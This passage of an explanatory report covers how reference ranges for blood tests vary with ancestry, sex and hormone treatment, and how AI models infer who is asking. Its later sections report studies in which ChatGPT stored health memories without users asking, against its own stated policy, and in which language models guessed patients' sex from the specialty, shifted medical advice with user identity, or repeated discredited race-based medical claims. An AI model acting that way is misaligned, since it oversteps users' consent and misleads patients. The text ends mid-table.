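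National labels can be even less informative. Madkhali (2026), *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia*, reports that the share of blood donors who are Duffy-null ranges from 78% in Jazan, in the south-west, to 27% in a northern province and 18% in a study of particular tribes. In Kuwait the share is about 3%. An assistant that treated "Arab" or "Middle Eastern" as a medical fact would be wrong about many people.

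Jazan also shows how badly a printed range can fit the local population. If 78% of donors there are Duffy-null and the laboratory's lower limit of 2.5 flags half of them, it flags about 40% of healthy donors instead of the intended 2.5%. This is a rough estimate from two small samples, and nearly all the donors with measured neutrophils were men. But an assistant that trusted the range on the report would repeat the error.

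Murtough and colleagues conclude that everyone starting clozapine should be offered the genetic test, whatever their ethnicity. They estimate that it costs between £60 and £169, and each person needs it only once. Kidney doctors can do something similar by measuring cystatin C, which gives a better estimate of kidney function but doesn't explain the creatinine difference.

### How HbA1c can read too low

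Glucose in the blood gradually sticks to haemoglobin, and HbA1c measures how much has accumulated. Red cells normally live for about 120 days. If they die sooner, the haemoglobin has less time to collect glucose, and HbA1c falls even though blood sugar has not changed.

This happens in people with G6PD deficiency, who have too little of an enzyme that protects red cells from damage. More than 400 million people have it, most with ancestors from Africa, Asia, the Middle East or the Mediterranean, and it usually causes no symptoms. The gene is on the X chromosome, so one faulty copy makes a man deficient. Women with one faulty copy vary in how deficient they are, because each of their cells uses only one of its two X chromosomes.

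If glucose attaches to haemoglobin at a steady rate, HbA1c is roughly proportional to the average age of the red cells. Cells that were one-sixth younger on average would therefore lower a reading of 5.5% to about 4.6%. *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance* (Bentley, Ntabadde and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two averages in African immigrants to the United States, 5.5% in those with normal G6PD activity and 4.6% in those with G6PD deficiency. The deficient group's blood sugar was no lower, and they had twice the share of newly made red cells, as expected if their older cells were dying early.

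The researchers compared HbA1c with a glucose tolerance test, which measures blood sugar before and two hours after a sugary drink. Of the 54 people with G6PD deficiency, 17 had abnormal glucose tolerance results, including four with diabetes. HbA1c missed all 17. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 20%, which is still very poor. HbA1c was also weak in people with normal G6PD activity, missing half of their abnormal results.

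The difference of 0.9 percentage points is about 10 mmol/mol. A man with G6PD deficiency whose HbA1c would otherwise be 50, above the diabetes cut-off of 48, would get a reading of 40. That is inside the usual reference range of 20–42, so an assistant that knew only the number would call it normal.

### Late diagnosis in Britain

Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, examined G6PD deficiency using DNA sequences and health records from two British studies, the UK Biobank (467,368 participants) and Genes & Health (43,011 people of Bangladeshi or Pakistani origin). About one in seven Black men and one in 63 Asian men carried a G6PD deficiency variant, compared with about one in 10,000 white men. Fewer than one in 50 of the male carriers had a recorded diagnosis.

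HbA1c became the routine test for diagnosing diabetes in Britain in 2011. Among men diagnosed with type 2 diabetes since then, carriers were on average 4.1 years older at diagnosis than non-carriers (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.7). Carriers with diabetes also had 37% higher odds of damage to small blood vessels, mainly in the eyes, though the true increase could be anywhere from 1% to 86%.

The size of the delay is uncertain because the estimate is based on about 30 carriers, only nine of them Black. The researchers also left out everyone diagnosed before 2011, when doctors relied on glucose tests. If carriers were not diagnosed late in that period, the case against HbA1c would be stronger. Still, the American results would lead one to expect a delay, and the carriers' other risk factors were similar to everyone else's.

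Martin and colleagues also give an example of how the test can mislead a doctor. They entered two imaginary Black men aged 40 with identical risk factors into a calculator that British GPs use, and it put both men's ten-year risk of diabetes at 48.6%. They then added the average HbA1c for non-carriers to one man's entry and the average for carriers to the other's. The non-carrier's estimate rose to 71%, while the carrier's fell to 30%, which was less accurate than his estimate without the blood test.

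Repeating the test would not help, because a second HbA1c would be low for the same reason. Yet British guidance advises GPs to confirm a diabetes diagnosis with the same test they used first.

A lower diabetes cut-off for all Black men would be a bad solution. It would help the one in seven who have the variant, but it would give the other six more false alarms. HbA1c may already overstate blood sugar in those six, as it can in people from ethnic minorities who don't have G6PD deficiency. A rule based on being Black or Asian would also miss affected people in Sardinia, where 11% of the population has the deficiency, according to *Quantifying the effect of glucose 6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency on glycated hemoglobin values* (2024).

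Correcting the number for people known to be deficient is more promising. When Bentley and colleagues added 0.9 points to each deficient person's HbA1c, the corrected values identified 12 of the 17 abnormal cases. But they had calculated the correction from the same people, so it looks more accurate than it would be elsewhere. The effect was larger in the Sardinian study of children with type 1 diabetes, where the deficiency lowered HbA1c by 1.3 points. Measuring glucose directly is more reliable, because the diabetes cut-offs for glucose do not depend on how long red cells live.

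### Sickle cell trait

People with sickle cell trait have one copy of the gene that causes sickle cell disease when inherited from both parents. Their red cells usually live about as long as anyone else's, but their unusual haemoglobin can interfere with some methods of measuring HbA1c, as *Major Discordance in Hemoglobin A1c Measurement in Sickle Cell Trait* (2026) explains. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on the laboratory's method as well as the person's genes.

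In *Influence of hemoglobinopathies and glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency on diagnosis of diabetes* (2020), a study of Tanzanian adults, HbA1c detected 22% of diabetes and prediabetes in people with the trait and 63% in people without it. The researchers used a single portable device and warn that their findings on the trait apply only to that device. HbA1c also performed poorly in people without the trait, wrongly flagging 49% of those with normal glucose tolerance.

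*Diagnostic Limitations of Hemoglobin A1c in the Setting of Compound Hemoglobinopathy* (2026) describes a more extreme case. A 63-year-old woman came to an emergency department with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and a blood glucose of 609 mg/dL. Her HbA1c was 4.8%, which looks healthy. Doctors had told her as a teenager that she had sickle cell trait, but she had sickle cell disease and another inherited blood disorder, alpha thalassaemia. Her earlier records showed fasting glucose as high as 144 mg/dL, above the diabetes cut-off of 126, alongside HbA1c results of 5.0% or less.

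### What an assistant can say

If someone asks about a neutrophil count of 1.3, an assistant can explain the Duffy-null variant without asking about race:

"This is below the usual limit of 1.5. Many healthy people have counts like this because of an inherited blood type called Duffy-null, which is most common in people with African or Middle Eastern ancestry. Your doctor can tell you whether you need a Duffy test. Other possible causes include medicines and infections. If you have a fever, you need medical help today."

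The assistant should not call the count harmless just because the user says they are Black. The patients in Girona with thyroid disease and drug reactions also came from backgrounds that suggested the variant. Even a Duffy test that confirms the variant doesn't exclude a second cause. *A Case of Duffy‐Null‐Associated Neutropenia in a Patient With Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* (2026) describes someone who had both the variant and a blood cancer. Earlier results help because the variant is present from birth. It could explain a count that has been near 1.3 for years, but it is a poor explanation for a recent fall from 3.0.

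Some neutrophil counts need attention whatever the person's genes. For people taking clozapine, Murtough and colleagues advise consulting a haematologist if the count is below 1.0 and the patient has a warning sign such as a lasting fever. A fever with a count below 0.5 requires urgent hospital assessment. An assistant should give this advice before explaining the variant.

HbA1c is harder to handle, because a normal result gives the user no reason to ask a follow-up question. Asking users whether they have G6PD deficiency achieves little, because so few carriers know. A Black man in Britain has about a 15% chance of carrying the variant, and answering "no" barely changes that. Asking about sickle cell trait is more useful, since some people remember being diagnosed. The woman with ketoacidosis could have mentioned her diagnosis, which, although incomplete, would have been a reason to measure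 her glucose directly.

The assistant can instead look for signs that conflict with the reading. If someone with an HbA1c of 40 mmol/mol mentions constant thirst, frequent urination or high readings on a home glucose meter, it should say that inherited red-cell conditions can make HbA1c read too low and suggest a blood glucose test. If the person has severe symptoms, such as vomiting or confusion, they need urgent care. If there are no such signs, the assistant need only add one sentence advising users with an inherited red-cell condition, or a family history of one, to ask about a fasting glucose or glucose tolerance test.

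## Sex-specific limits for heart, iron and liver tests

Most people know their sex, but few know their Duffy type or whether they carry a G6PD variant. Laboratories already split many ranges by sex, and for haemoglobin the split clearly helps, since a shared range would miss anaemic men. That doesn't mean every test should have a separate limit for women. Separate limits detect more heart damage in women, but nobody has yet shown that they prevent heart attacks. A separate range for ferritin can make iron deficiency look normal. For the liver enzyme ALT, the limit depends about as much on which healthy volunteers are chosen as on their sex.

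### Where the troponin limit comes from

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. To diagnose a heart attack, doctors look for a troponin level that rises or falls between tests, with at least one result above the limit. They also need evidence that the heart was short of blood, such as chest pain or changes on an electrocardiogram.

In *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), a joint statement for four cardiac societies, Mills, Newby and colleagues explain why the troponin limit comes from healthy people. Researchers can't choose it by checking how well it picks out heart attacks, because the diagnosis depends on troponin. They use the 99th percentile instead of the usual 97.5th because many other conditions raise troponin. Timbrell lists sepsis, clots in the lungs and extreme exertion among them. Doctors therefore use a reference limit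 as if it were a decision limit.

The 99th percentile is also hard to estimate. With the standard 120 volunteers, there is a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) that none has a result above the true limit. A laboratory would need 299 volunteers of each sex to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Healthy women have less troponin in their blood than healthy men, probably in part because their hearts are smaller. On a widely used Abbott test, the limit is 16 ng/L for women and 34 for men, or 26 if both sexes share one limit. Using separate limits therefore flags more women and fewer men. For example, a woman with a result of 20 is flagged only under the women's limit, and a man with a result of 30 only under the shared one.

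The gap between the limits for men and women depends on the test. *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women* lists a German study that used another company's troponin test, with limits of 30 for women and 36 for men.

### The Scottish trial

The largest study of separate limits is High-STEACS, a trial of 48,282 patients with a suspected heart attack, 47% of them women, at ten Scottish hospitals. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) analyses its results by sex.

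At first, every hospital used an older troponin test with one limit for both sexes, either 40 or 50 ng/L depending on the hospital. The researchers randomly assigned hospitals to switch early or late to Abbott's more sensitive test, with limits of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. Laboratories ran both tests on every patient throughout the study, but doctors saw only results from the test their hospital was using. This let the researchers identify patients whom the old test had missed.

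The new test and limits raised the number of women identified as having heart muscle damage by 42%, from 3,521 to 4,991. The number of men rose by 6%, from 5,068 to 5,369. Before the change, 16% of the women and 20% of the men were identified as having damage. Afterwards the shares were almost equal, at 22% and 21%.

Many of the extra women had not had a heart attack. Doctors reviewed the records and agreed on a diagnosis for 1,270 of them. About 32% had the classic kind of heart attack, in which a clot forms on a diseased artery wall, and 15% had one brought on by another illness or strain. The remaining 53% had heart muscle damage from causes other than a shortage of blood. This damage can be serious, but the usual heart attack drugs may not help.

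The table covers all patients above the new limits, including those whom the old test would have missed.

| | Women, old test | Women, new test | Men, old test | Men, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an angiogram (X-ray of the heart's arteries) | 18% | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| Had an artery reopened or bypassed | 10% | 15% | 26% | 34% |
| Started a statin | 11% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year | 18% | 17% | 18% | 15% |

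Treatment increased for both sexes, but women still received much less than men. The different mix of diagnoses explains only part of the gap. Among patients with a classic heart attack, 53% of the women and 73% of the men had an angiogram after the change.

Outcomes did not clearly improve for either sex under the new test. After adjustment, women's risk was 1.11 times their earlier risk (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33) and men's was 0.85 times theirs (0.71 to 1.01). In *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, the cardiologist Sharonne Hayes told TCTMD that a better test achieves nothing if doctors don't use its results to improve care.

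The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, though. Only the newly identified women could gain from the new limit, and they made up 29% of the women compared. About 13% of them had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year. If better treatment had cut that risk by a fifth, the rate for all the women compared would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

### How much of the change came from splitting the limit

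High-STEACS changed the test and the limits at the same time, so the 42% increase overstates the effect of splitting by sex. At least 569 of the 1,470 newly identified women had results above 26, so a shared limit of 26 on the new test would also have identified them.

The best evidence for the women's limit comes from women with results between 16 and 26, whom a shared limit would have missed. About 13% of them had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, the same share as among the newly identified women above 26. Only 2% of women below 16 did. The women between 16 and 26 were clearly at risk, although the trial can't show how much treatment would have helped them.

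Lee and colleagues also defend the higher limit for men. Men below 34 had about the same risk as women below 16, which they take as a sign that the men's limit didn't wrongly exclude anyone. That argument is weaker, because most of those men probably had very low results, so a higher risk among the few between 26 and 34 would hardly change the average.

The same level may also mean different things in women and men. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* cites a study of 19,501 people in which, compared with a reading close to zero, a troponin of 10 ng/L was associated with 9.7 times the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death in women and 5.6 times the risk in men. These are ratios, so they don't show that the women's absolute risk was higher.

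Results from other studies are mixed. In an earlier Scottish group of 1,126 patients, the more sensitive test with separate limits raised the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack from 11% to 22%, and the share of men from 19% to 21%. *Sex-specific effects of implementing a high-sensitivity troponin I assay* (Kimenai, Lindahl and colleagues, 2020) covered 12,489 patients in Sweden. According to the same review, diagnoses rose by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, with no major effect on outcomes. Separate limits alone should have raised the women's figure much more than the men's, so the more sensitive test probably caused most of the increase in Sweden.

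The Scottish and Swedish studies used tests for troponin I. With the other kind of test, for troponin T, separate limits for men and women once seemed pointless. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* describes a study of 2,734 patients in which separate limits changed the diagnosis of two women and one man. Mills and colleagues expect a larger effect with the latest troponin T test, because it can measure the low levels in many more healthy women and its limit for women is half the limit for men.

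### A new definition before the trial results

NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS in England, asked for studies of how separate limits for men and women affect treatment and outcomes in *Research recommendation(s) from an individual piece of guidance* (2020). The CODE-MI trial should answer this question more directly than High-STEACS did, because its 30 hospitals already used a sensitive test and changed only the women's limit. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn* lists CODE-MI as active but no longer recruiting, and its results do not appear to be out yet. A Danish trial is also testing separate limits, and Strandkjær's *DANSPOT* (2024) describes its design.

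Without waiting for these trials, the cardiac societies made separate limits for men and women part of the definition of heart muscle damage in August 2026. Their 2018 definition had recommended separate limits. Nicholas Mills, who co-chaired the 2026 statement and helped to run High-STEACS, argues with colleagues that a shared limit systematically overlooks damage in women. Their argument about bias is sound, because a shared limit flags a smaller share of healthy women than of healthy men. CODE-MI may settle whether women live longer when separate limits are used.

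Age affects troponin as much as sex does, but no manufacturer has sought approval for age-adjusted limits. Among patients with a possible heart attack, one in three over 75 has a raised level, compared with one in 20 under 50. Some of the older patients are having heart attacks, and others have long-standing heart or kidney disease. A higher limit for older people would reduce false alarms, but it could label that disease as normal.

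*Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms* (Favaro, 2026) describes how Karen Humphrey went to hospital at 47 with squeezing in her chest and pain down one arm. Doctors said her troponin was too low for a heart attack. She insisted on more tests, and an angiogram found a 90% blockage. Her pain later returned, and emergency staff sent her home several times because her troponin was not very high. She finally refused to leave, and had another heart attack while staff were monitoring her heart.

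A women's limit might not have changed the first result, because an artery can be badly narrowed before any heart muscle dies. An assistant should therefore never use a troponin result to reassure someone who has symptoms. Anyone with chest pain or tightness needs emergency care whatever their troponin result. Mills and colleagues report that women are more likely than men to also have nausea, breathlessness or pain between the shoulder blades, so the assistant should ask about those symptoms. If the person is well and only wants to understand an old report, the assistant needs the limit printed on it, because troponin results from different manufacturers' tests are not interchangeable.

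### Ferritin and hidden iron deficiency

Low ferritin is the usual sign that the body is short of iron. Laboratories often set the lower limit at about 10 to 15 µg/L for women and about 20 to 30 µg/L for men. Women do have lower ferritin than men, but much of the difference comes from iron lost through periods and pregnancy. Many women who feel well enough to volunteer for a reference study are already short of iron.

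Suppose a laboratory recruits 1,000 women to set the reference range for an iron test, and 250 of them are iron deficient. The lower reference limit cuts off the lowest 2.5%, or 25 women. Even if all 25 are deficient, the other 225 deficient women fall inside the range, so the test detects at most one case in ten. Recruiting more women would make the limit more precise but leave it too low.

A decision limit avoids this problem, because researchers can choose it by comparing ferritin with better evidence of iron stores, such as a bone marrow sample. Several organisations have set limits this way, and their limits are the same for both sexes. The World Health Organization's 2020 guideline uses 15 µg/L for healthy adults and 70 µg/L for adults with an infection or inflammation, which raises ferritin. That same year, the American Gastroenterological Association recommended 45 µg/L for people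 with anaemia. Community laboratories in Ontario moved to 30 µg/L in 2024, and some haematologists want 50 µg/L.

Timbrell uses an example to show why inflammation matters. A reading of 51 would be very high for the inflammation marker C-reactive protein but normal for ferritin. If one patient had both results, however, the ferritin would be below the World Health Organization's limit of 70, and the patient might well be short of iron.

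According to the American Gastroenterological Association's review, a ferritin limit of 15 ng/mL detects 59% of people with anaemia who have iron deficiency and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. Raising the limit to 45 ng/mL detects 85% but wrongly flags 8%.

The choice of ferritin limit greatly changes how many women are classed as iron deficient. A 2023 analysis of US national survey data, led by Angela Weyand, covered girls and women aged 12 to 21. About 17% were iron deficient at a limit of 15 µg/L, 39% at 25 µg/L and more than three-quarters at 50 µg/L. Only about 6% had iron-deficiency anaemia.

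The argument about overtreatment is based on the last two figures. With a ferritin limit of 50, most young women would be diagnosed with iron deficiency, although few of them are anaemic and many feel well. Iron tablets often cause constipation and nausea. A doctor who blames a patient's tiredness on a ferritin of 40 may stop looking for the real cause.

A French trial from 2012 supports giving iron to some of these women. Vaucher and colleagues gave iron or a placebo to 198 women who were tired but not anaemic and had ferritin below 50. After 12 weeks, fatigue scores had fallen by about 48% with iron and 29% with the placebo, so the placebo group had about three-fifths of the improvement seen with iron. The trial did not test iron in women who weren't tired.

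If a woman's ferritin is 18 and her report gives a range of 13 to 150, an assistant that relies on the printed range will tell her the result is normal. It should say that 18 is inside her laboratory's range but below the limits that several medical bodies use, and ask whether she is tired or has heavy periods. The same limit can apply to a man or to a woman after menopause, but the assistant should ask them different questions because periods can't explain the low iron. A doctor would want to rule out bleeding from the bowel.

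### ALT limits and the 2026 liver guideline

For ALT, which leaks from damaged liver cells, many laboratories set the upper limit between 40 and 55 U/L, and some use the same figure for both sexes. Researchers have proposed reducing these limits, based on stricter rules about who counts as healthy. In 2002, Prati and colleagues in Milan recalculated the limits from blood donors without signs of metabolic or liver disease. The men's limit fell from 40 to 30 and the women's from 30 to 19. The American College of Gastroenterology's 2017 guideline gives similar upper limits, 29 to 33 for men and 19 to 25 for women.

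Choosing healthier volunteers therefore moved each limit by about as much as the difference between the sexes. An ordinary reference group includes many people with undiagnosed fatty liver, whose results raise the upper limit, just as iron deficiency lowers the women's ferritin limit. If a laboratory sets separate ALT limits for men and women without screening its volunteers, both limits will be too high.

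Lower limits also produce more false positives. Prati's team checked how well each pair of limits identified people with hepatitis C. The new limits identified 76% of them instead of 55%, but wrongly flagged 11.5% of uninfected people instead of 2.6%. Among 1,000 people of whom 20 are infected, the new limits would identify about four more cases and produce nearly 90 more false positives.

The British Society of Gastroenterology published a guideline on 18 November 2026 that covers what should happen after a result like this. According to Liver UK, it recommends that doctors check for liver scarring in two steps, first with a score called FIB-4 and then, if necessary, with another blood test or a scan that measures liver stiffness. People who have abnormal liver tests or drink harmful amounts of alcohol should have this check. For the first time, the guideline also recommends assessing people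 with type 2 diabetes, taking into account their age, fitness and other illnesses.

The formula for FIB-4 has no term for sex:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) ÷ (platelets × √ALT)

AST is another liver enzyme, and platelets are cells that help blood clot. A 60-year-old with an AST of 38, an ALT of 25 and a platelet count of 150 has a score of (60 × 38) ÷ (150 × 5), or 3.0. In people under 65, doctors usually take a score below 1.3 to mean advanced scarring is unlikely, so this person needs the second step even though an ALT of 25 is within almost every laboratory's range. Because ALT is in the denominator, a higher ALT would lower the score.

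The dispute over ALT limits therefore matters less than it used to for someone with type 2 diabetes, because the FIB-4 check no longer has to wait for an abnormal result. An assistant that knows a user has diabetes can mention the check whatever their ALT. This is more useful than choosing between limits of 19 and 55, especially as people with advanced liver disease can have normal liver tests.

Some patients have an abnormal result that nobody follows up. Liver UK describes the case of Stephen, who had type 2 diabetes and whose liver tests were abnormal in 2014. Nobody referred him for further assessment. Doctors diagnosed cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, in 2024, and he died within four months, aged 62. A lower ALT limit would not have helped Stephen, because his results were already abnormal under the existing one. Similarly, many women in the Scottish troponin trial had an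 abnormal result but no angiogram.

### Transgender patients and the question to ask

Asking for someone's "sex" may not settle which range applies, because the answer could mean sex recorded at birth, the sex on hospital records or gender. Timbrell writes that transgender patients may need their own ranges, and that without them somebody has to decide which existing range to use.

Sex differences in haemoglobin depend largely on hormones. Testosterone raises haemoglobin, while oestrogen treatment that suppresses testosterone lowers it. Most of the change happens in the first three months of treatment, which is consistent with the lifespan of red cells. Dina Greene and colleagues measured blood counts in transgender adults on stable hormone treatment. They advise using the men's range for people taking testosterone and the women's range for people taking oestrogen.

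The printed range may instead follow the sex in the hospital's records. Suppose a transgender man has taken testosterone for two years, but the laboratory still has him down as female. His haemoglobin is 125 g/L. Under the invented ranges from earlier sections, his report lists a range of 115–155 and does not flag his result. He is anaemic by the men's range of 130–170, so an assistant that relies on the report will falsely reassure him.

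For haemoglobin, it is better to ask, "Do you take testosterone, oestrogen or a hormone blocker, and when did you start?" This would also help men whose prostate cancer treatment blocks testosterone, since their haemoglobin tends to fall too. Someone who started hormones six weeks ago may be between the male and female ranges, so the assistant should say whether the result is normal by each range and suggest comparing it with one from before treatment.

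For ferritin, the assistant should ask about periods and other blood loss. A transgender man whose periods have stopped on testosterone no longer loses iron through menstruation, and neither does a woman whose periods have stopped because of a hormonal coil.

Kidney function is more difficult because the equations require an entry for sex. The 2021 creatinine equation gives a 30-year-old with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL an eGFR of 76 as a man and 57 as a woman. Only the second is below 60, the decision limit for chronic kidney disease. Testosterone builds muscle, which raises creatinine, so the male figure may be closer for someone who has taken it for years, but nobody can be sure for a particular patient. An assistant can give both estimates and suggest a cystatin C test, since sex changes the estimate from the 2012 cystatin C equation by only about 7%.

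The evidence is thinnest for troponin. In a study of healthy transgender adults on long-term hormones, Greene's team found higher levels in those taking testosterone than in those taking oestrogen. But each group had fewer than 100 people, and a group needs 299 to have a good chance of including even one result above the true 99th percentile. Until larger studies exist, it is safer to repeat the test when a result is above the women's limit, since missing a heart attack is much worse than repeating a blood test.

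## Whether a model can know who is asking

An assistant has to know whose blood the laboratory tested before it can apply a women's troponin limit or a men's haemoglobin range. It can rely on what the user says, an uploaded report, details saved from earlier conversations, or a guess based on the user's name, writing style or topic. Only the report is linked to the blood sample. Saved details and guesses describe the user, who may be asking about someone else.

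### How each source can be wrong

What users say about themselves is usually good evidence, but the test result may be someone else's. A user might ask, "I'm a 42-year-old woman, is a haemoglobin of 125 OK?" If the result is her father's, it is low for him, and the women's range would falsely reassure them both. It would also be low for her day-old baby, because newborns normally have much more haemoglobin than adults.

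An uploaded report usually gives the patient's name, sex and date of birth. The recorded sex can point to the wrong range, as it did for a transgender man whose laboratory still listed him as female. The report may be years old, so the assistant should work out the patient's age on the day of the test. If the name on the report differs from the account holder's, the assistant has good reason to ask whose result it is.

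Saved details are a newer source of information about who is asking. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about people who donated their chat histories. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. Most (84%) came directly from what the user had said, so invention was not the main problem. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save health information unless the user asks, yet it had stored health information about 35% of the 65 participants with any saved memories.

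Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and also found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of memories without being asked. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed requests worded differently. Zaman and Hoque also found that the memory feature tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. Someone who once asked whether tiredness could mean anaemia might have "anaemic" on their profile. Their data end in February 2026, and OpenAI's newer memory system, which builds a profile from many conversations in the background, may behave differently.

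Even an accurate memory can go out of date. A saved age of 39 is wrong within a year, and the upper limit for women's GGT in the Nordic ranges nearly doubles at 40. A memory can also be wrong from the start if the user asks about their mother and the assistant saves her details as the user's own.

### Guessing from the topic

A model can guess a patient's sex from the medical subject alone. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. They removed every mention of the patient's sex and told four models to answer "male" or "female". All four chose female every time for haematology and male every time for cardiology. The 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so each of these results depends on very few cases. The paper's discussion also contradicts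 its results on cardiology.

If an assistant made the same guesses about blood results, either guess could falsely reassure someone. A man with a haemoglobin of 125 g/L would get the women's range, so his result would look normal. A woman with a troponin of 20 ng/L on the Abbott test would get the men's limit, and her result would look normal too.

The models guessed much less when the researchers let them abstain. GPT-4o mini abstained every time, and the other three did so in 58% to 84% of cases. These are older models, but developers should still always include an "unknown" option when they make a model fill in a patient's sex.

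Some inferences about a user are safe. If a user says she is 30 weeks pregnant and the result is hers, the assistant does not need to ask her sex. A name, a dialect or an interest in heart disease is much weaker evidence.

### The same question after different conversations

The most direct test of whether a user's writing affects medical advice is *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). The researchers used a public collection of 8,011 real conversations between various language models and 1,396 people, who had also given their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before the same new question, as if the user had carried on chatting, so only the earlier conversation could affect the answer.

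The medical questions asked whether to seek care for a symptom, such as a headache that had lasted two days, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. A doctor, Ann Hui Ching, reviewed them and labelled which answers should depend on the user's identity. All 102 medical questions use symptoms for which everybody should get the same advice, so a consistent difference in answers between groups counts as an error.

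The researchers tested Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion). Llama's answers differed between Black and white users on just under half of the medical questions. Overall, both models were more likely to advise non-white users to seek care than white users, except for people of mixed ethnicity, who got that advice less often. Older people also got this advice less often than younger people with the same symptoms, which is worrying because older people are more likely to be seriously ill.

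Answers to a question "differed" if the gap between groups in the model's probability of saying "yes" was statistically significant, even if the advice did not switch from "yes" to "no". With thousands of conversations, a tiny gap can be significant. Across all the questions, the average shifts by gender and ethnicity were no more than about 0.1 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. The researchers had also chosen the wording and duration of each symptom that left the model least certain, which makes its answers easier to sway.

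The study also doesn't show that the models inferred anyone's race. Some users may have stated their identity, and people from different groups may have discussed different subjects. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the effect of race is hard to separate from that of region. Still, an assistant has no good reason to change its advice about the same symptom, even slightly, because of an earlier chat about politics.

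### Adding a line about the patient

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026) tested six models on 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question once without an added opening and six times with different short openings that gave the patient's race and sex, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". In 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%), the answer with an opening differed from the answer without one.

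The researchers list several reasons for caution. Race or sex can be clinically relevant, so a changed answer isn't always a worse one. They used software to detect stereotypes in the explanations, and no clinician checked the results. The openings also contradicted some of the questions, because the program used an age of 45 when it found none at the start of the case. One case began by describing a 45-year-old white man and continued with a 25-year-old woman who had double vision. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, changed its answer to that case under four of the six openings.

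A model could make a similar mistake when a user asks about a relative. If a 45-year-old man introduces himself and then pastes in his daughter's result, the model also has two people to choose between. His message would be easier to follow than the garbled sentence, so the study can't show how often a model would choose the wrong person.

The 20.3% also includes random variation. The models answered at a setting that allows their output to vary, so some answers would have changed even if the opening had stayed the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which six models chose a different action in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of identical runs. The tasks were different, but 20.3% is within that range.

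Young and Matthews measured this variation themselves by testing 17 models on cases of patients in pain. They gave the patient's race and sex either directly or only through a name, with two names per group in the cases they wrote. They compared each patient with a white man with the same case. In the main study, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests, and pain ratings differed by at most one point out of ten. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Depending on that choice, the white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

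This is reassuring but doesn't contradict Kearney and colleagues. In their first study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, while Kearney's team could detect shifts of one or two points. A name or label may have little effect on most answers and still change a few that were already close.

### Patients who don't sound like a textbook

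The way a patient describes their illness can make a model less accurate, even if the model guesses nothing about their race or sex. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (July 2026), Singh, Deka and Chennareddy had a language model retell each of 1,000 exam cases in three voices: one clinical, one that dwelt on money and work, and one that used family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the second and 53.1% in the third.

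One case describes a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, in two versions. The clinical version states that the patient has no hallucinations, and eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the other, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and eight of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations.

The retellings were not the words of real patients. They were also at least twice as long as the clinical versions and often added details, so Singh and colleagues don't claim that voice alone caused the errors. About half of the retellings didn't give the patient's age as a number, which explained a small part of the gap. Three doctors who checked 300 retellings found no missing or altered facts.

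Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking closed only 14% of the gap. Having them rewrite the story as a clinical summary and answer from the summary alone worked better. This cut the loss of accuracy from 9.8 points to 4.7 in the 11 models that could do it, but the summaries sometimes included invented details.

An assistant that interprets blood results could show its summary to the user: "Haemoglobin 125 g/L, man, 58, tired for two months. Is that right?" The user could then correct an invented age, or explain that the result is his wife's.

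### Differences that medicine has dropped

An assistant that knows exactly who the patient is can still misuse that information. The best-known evidence is from 2023, when Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race in medicine, five times each. All four gave discredited race-based answers in some runs. Some errors appeared in only one or two of the five runs, so asking each question once could have missed them.

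Models wrongly used race in the kidney calculation even when the question did not mention it. For lung capacity, they did so only when the question described the patient as Black, so telling an assistant one's race can make its answer worse.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the kidney error in three models from around 2024. They invented 20,000 patients, gave each model their age, sex, race and creatinine, and asked it to estimate their GFR. They then fitted each model's answers with an equation of the same form as the old race-adjusted one, which gave a multiplier for how much higher the model's estimate was for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same age, sex and creatinine.

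| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Estimate for a Black patient if a white patient's is 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 64 |
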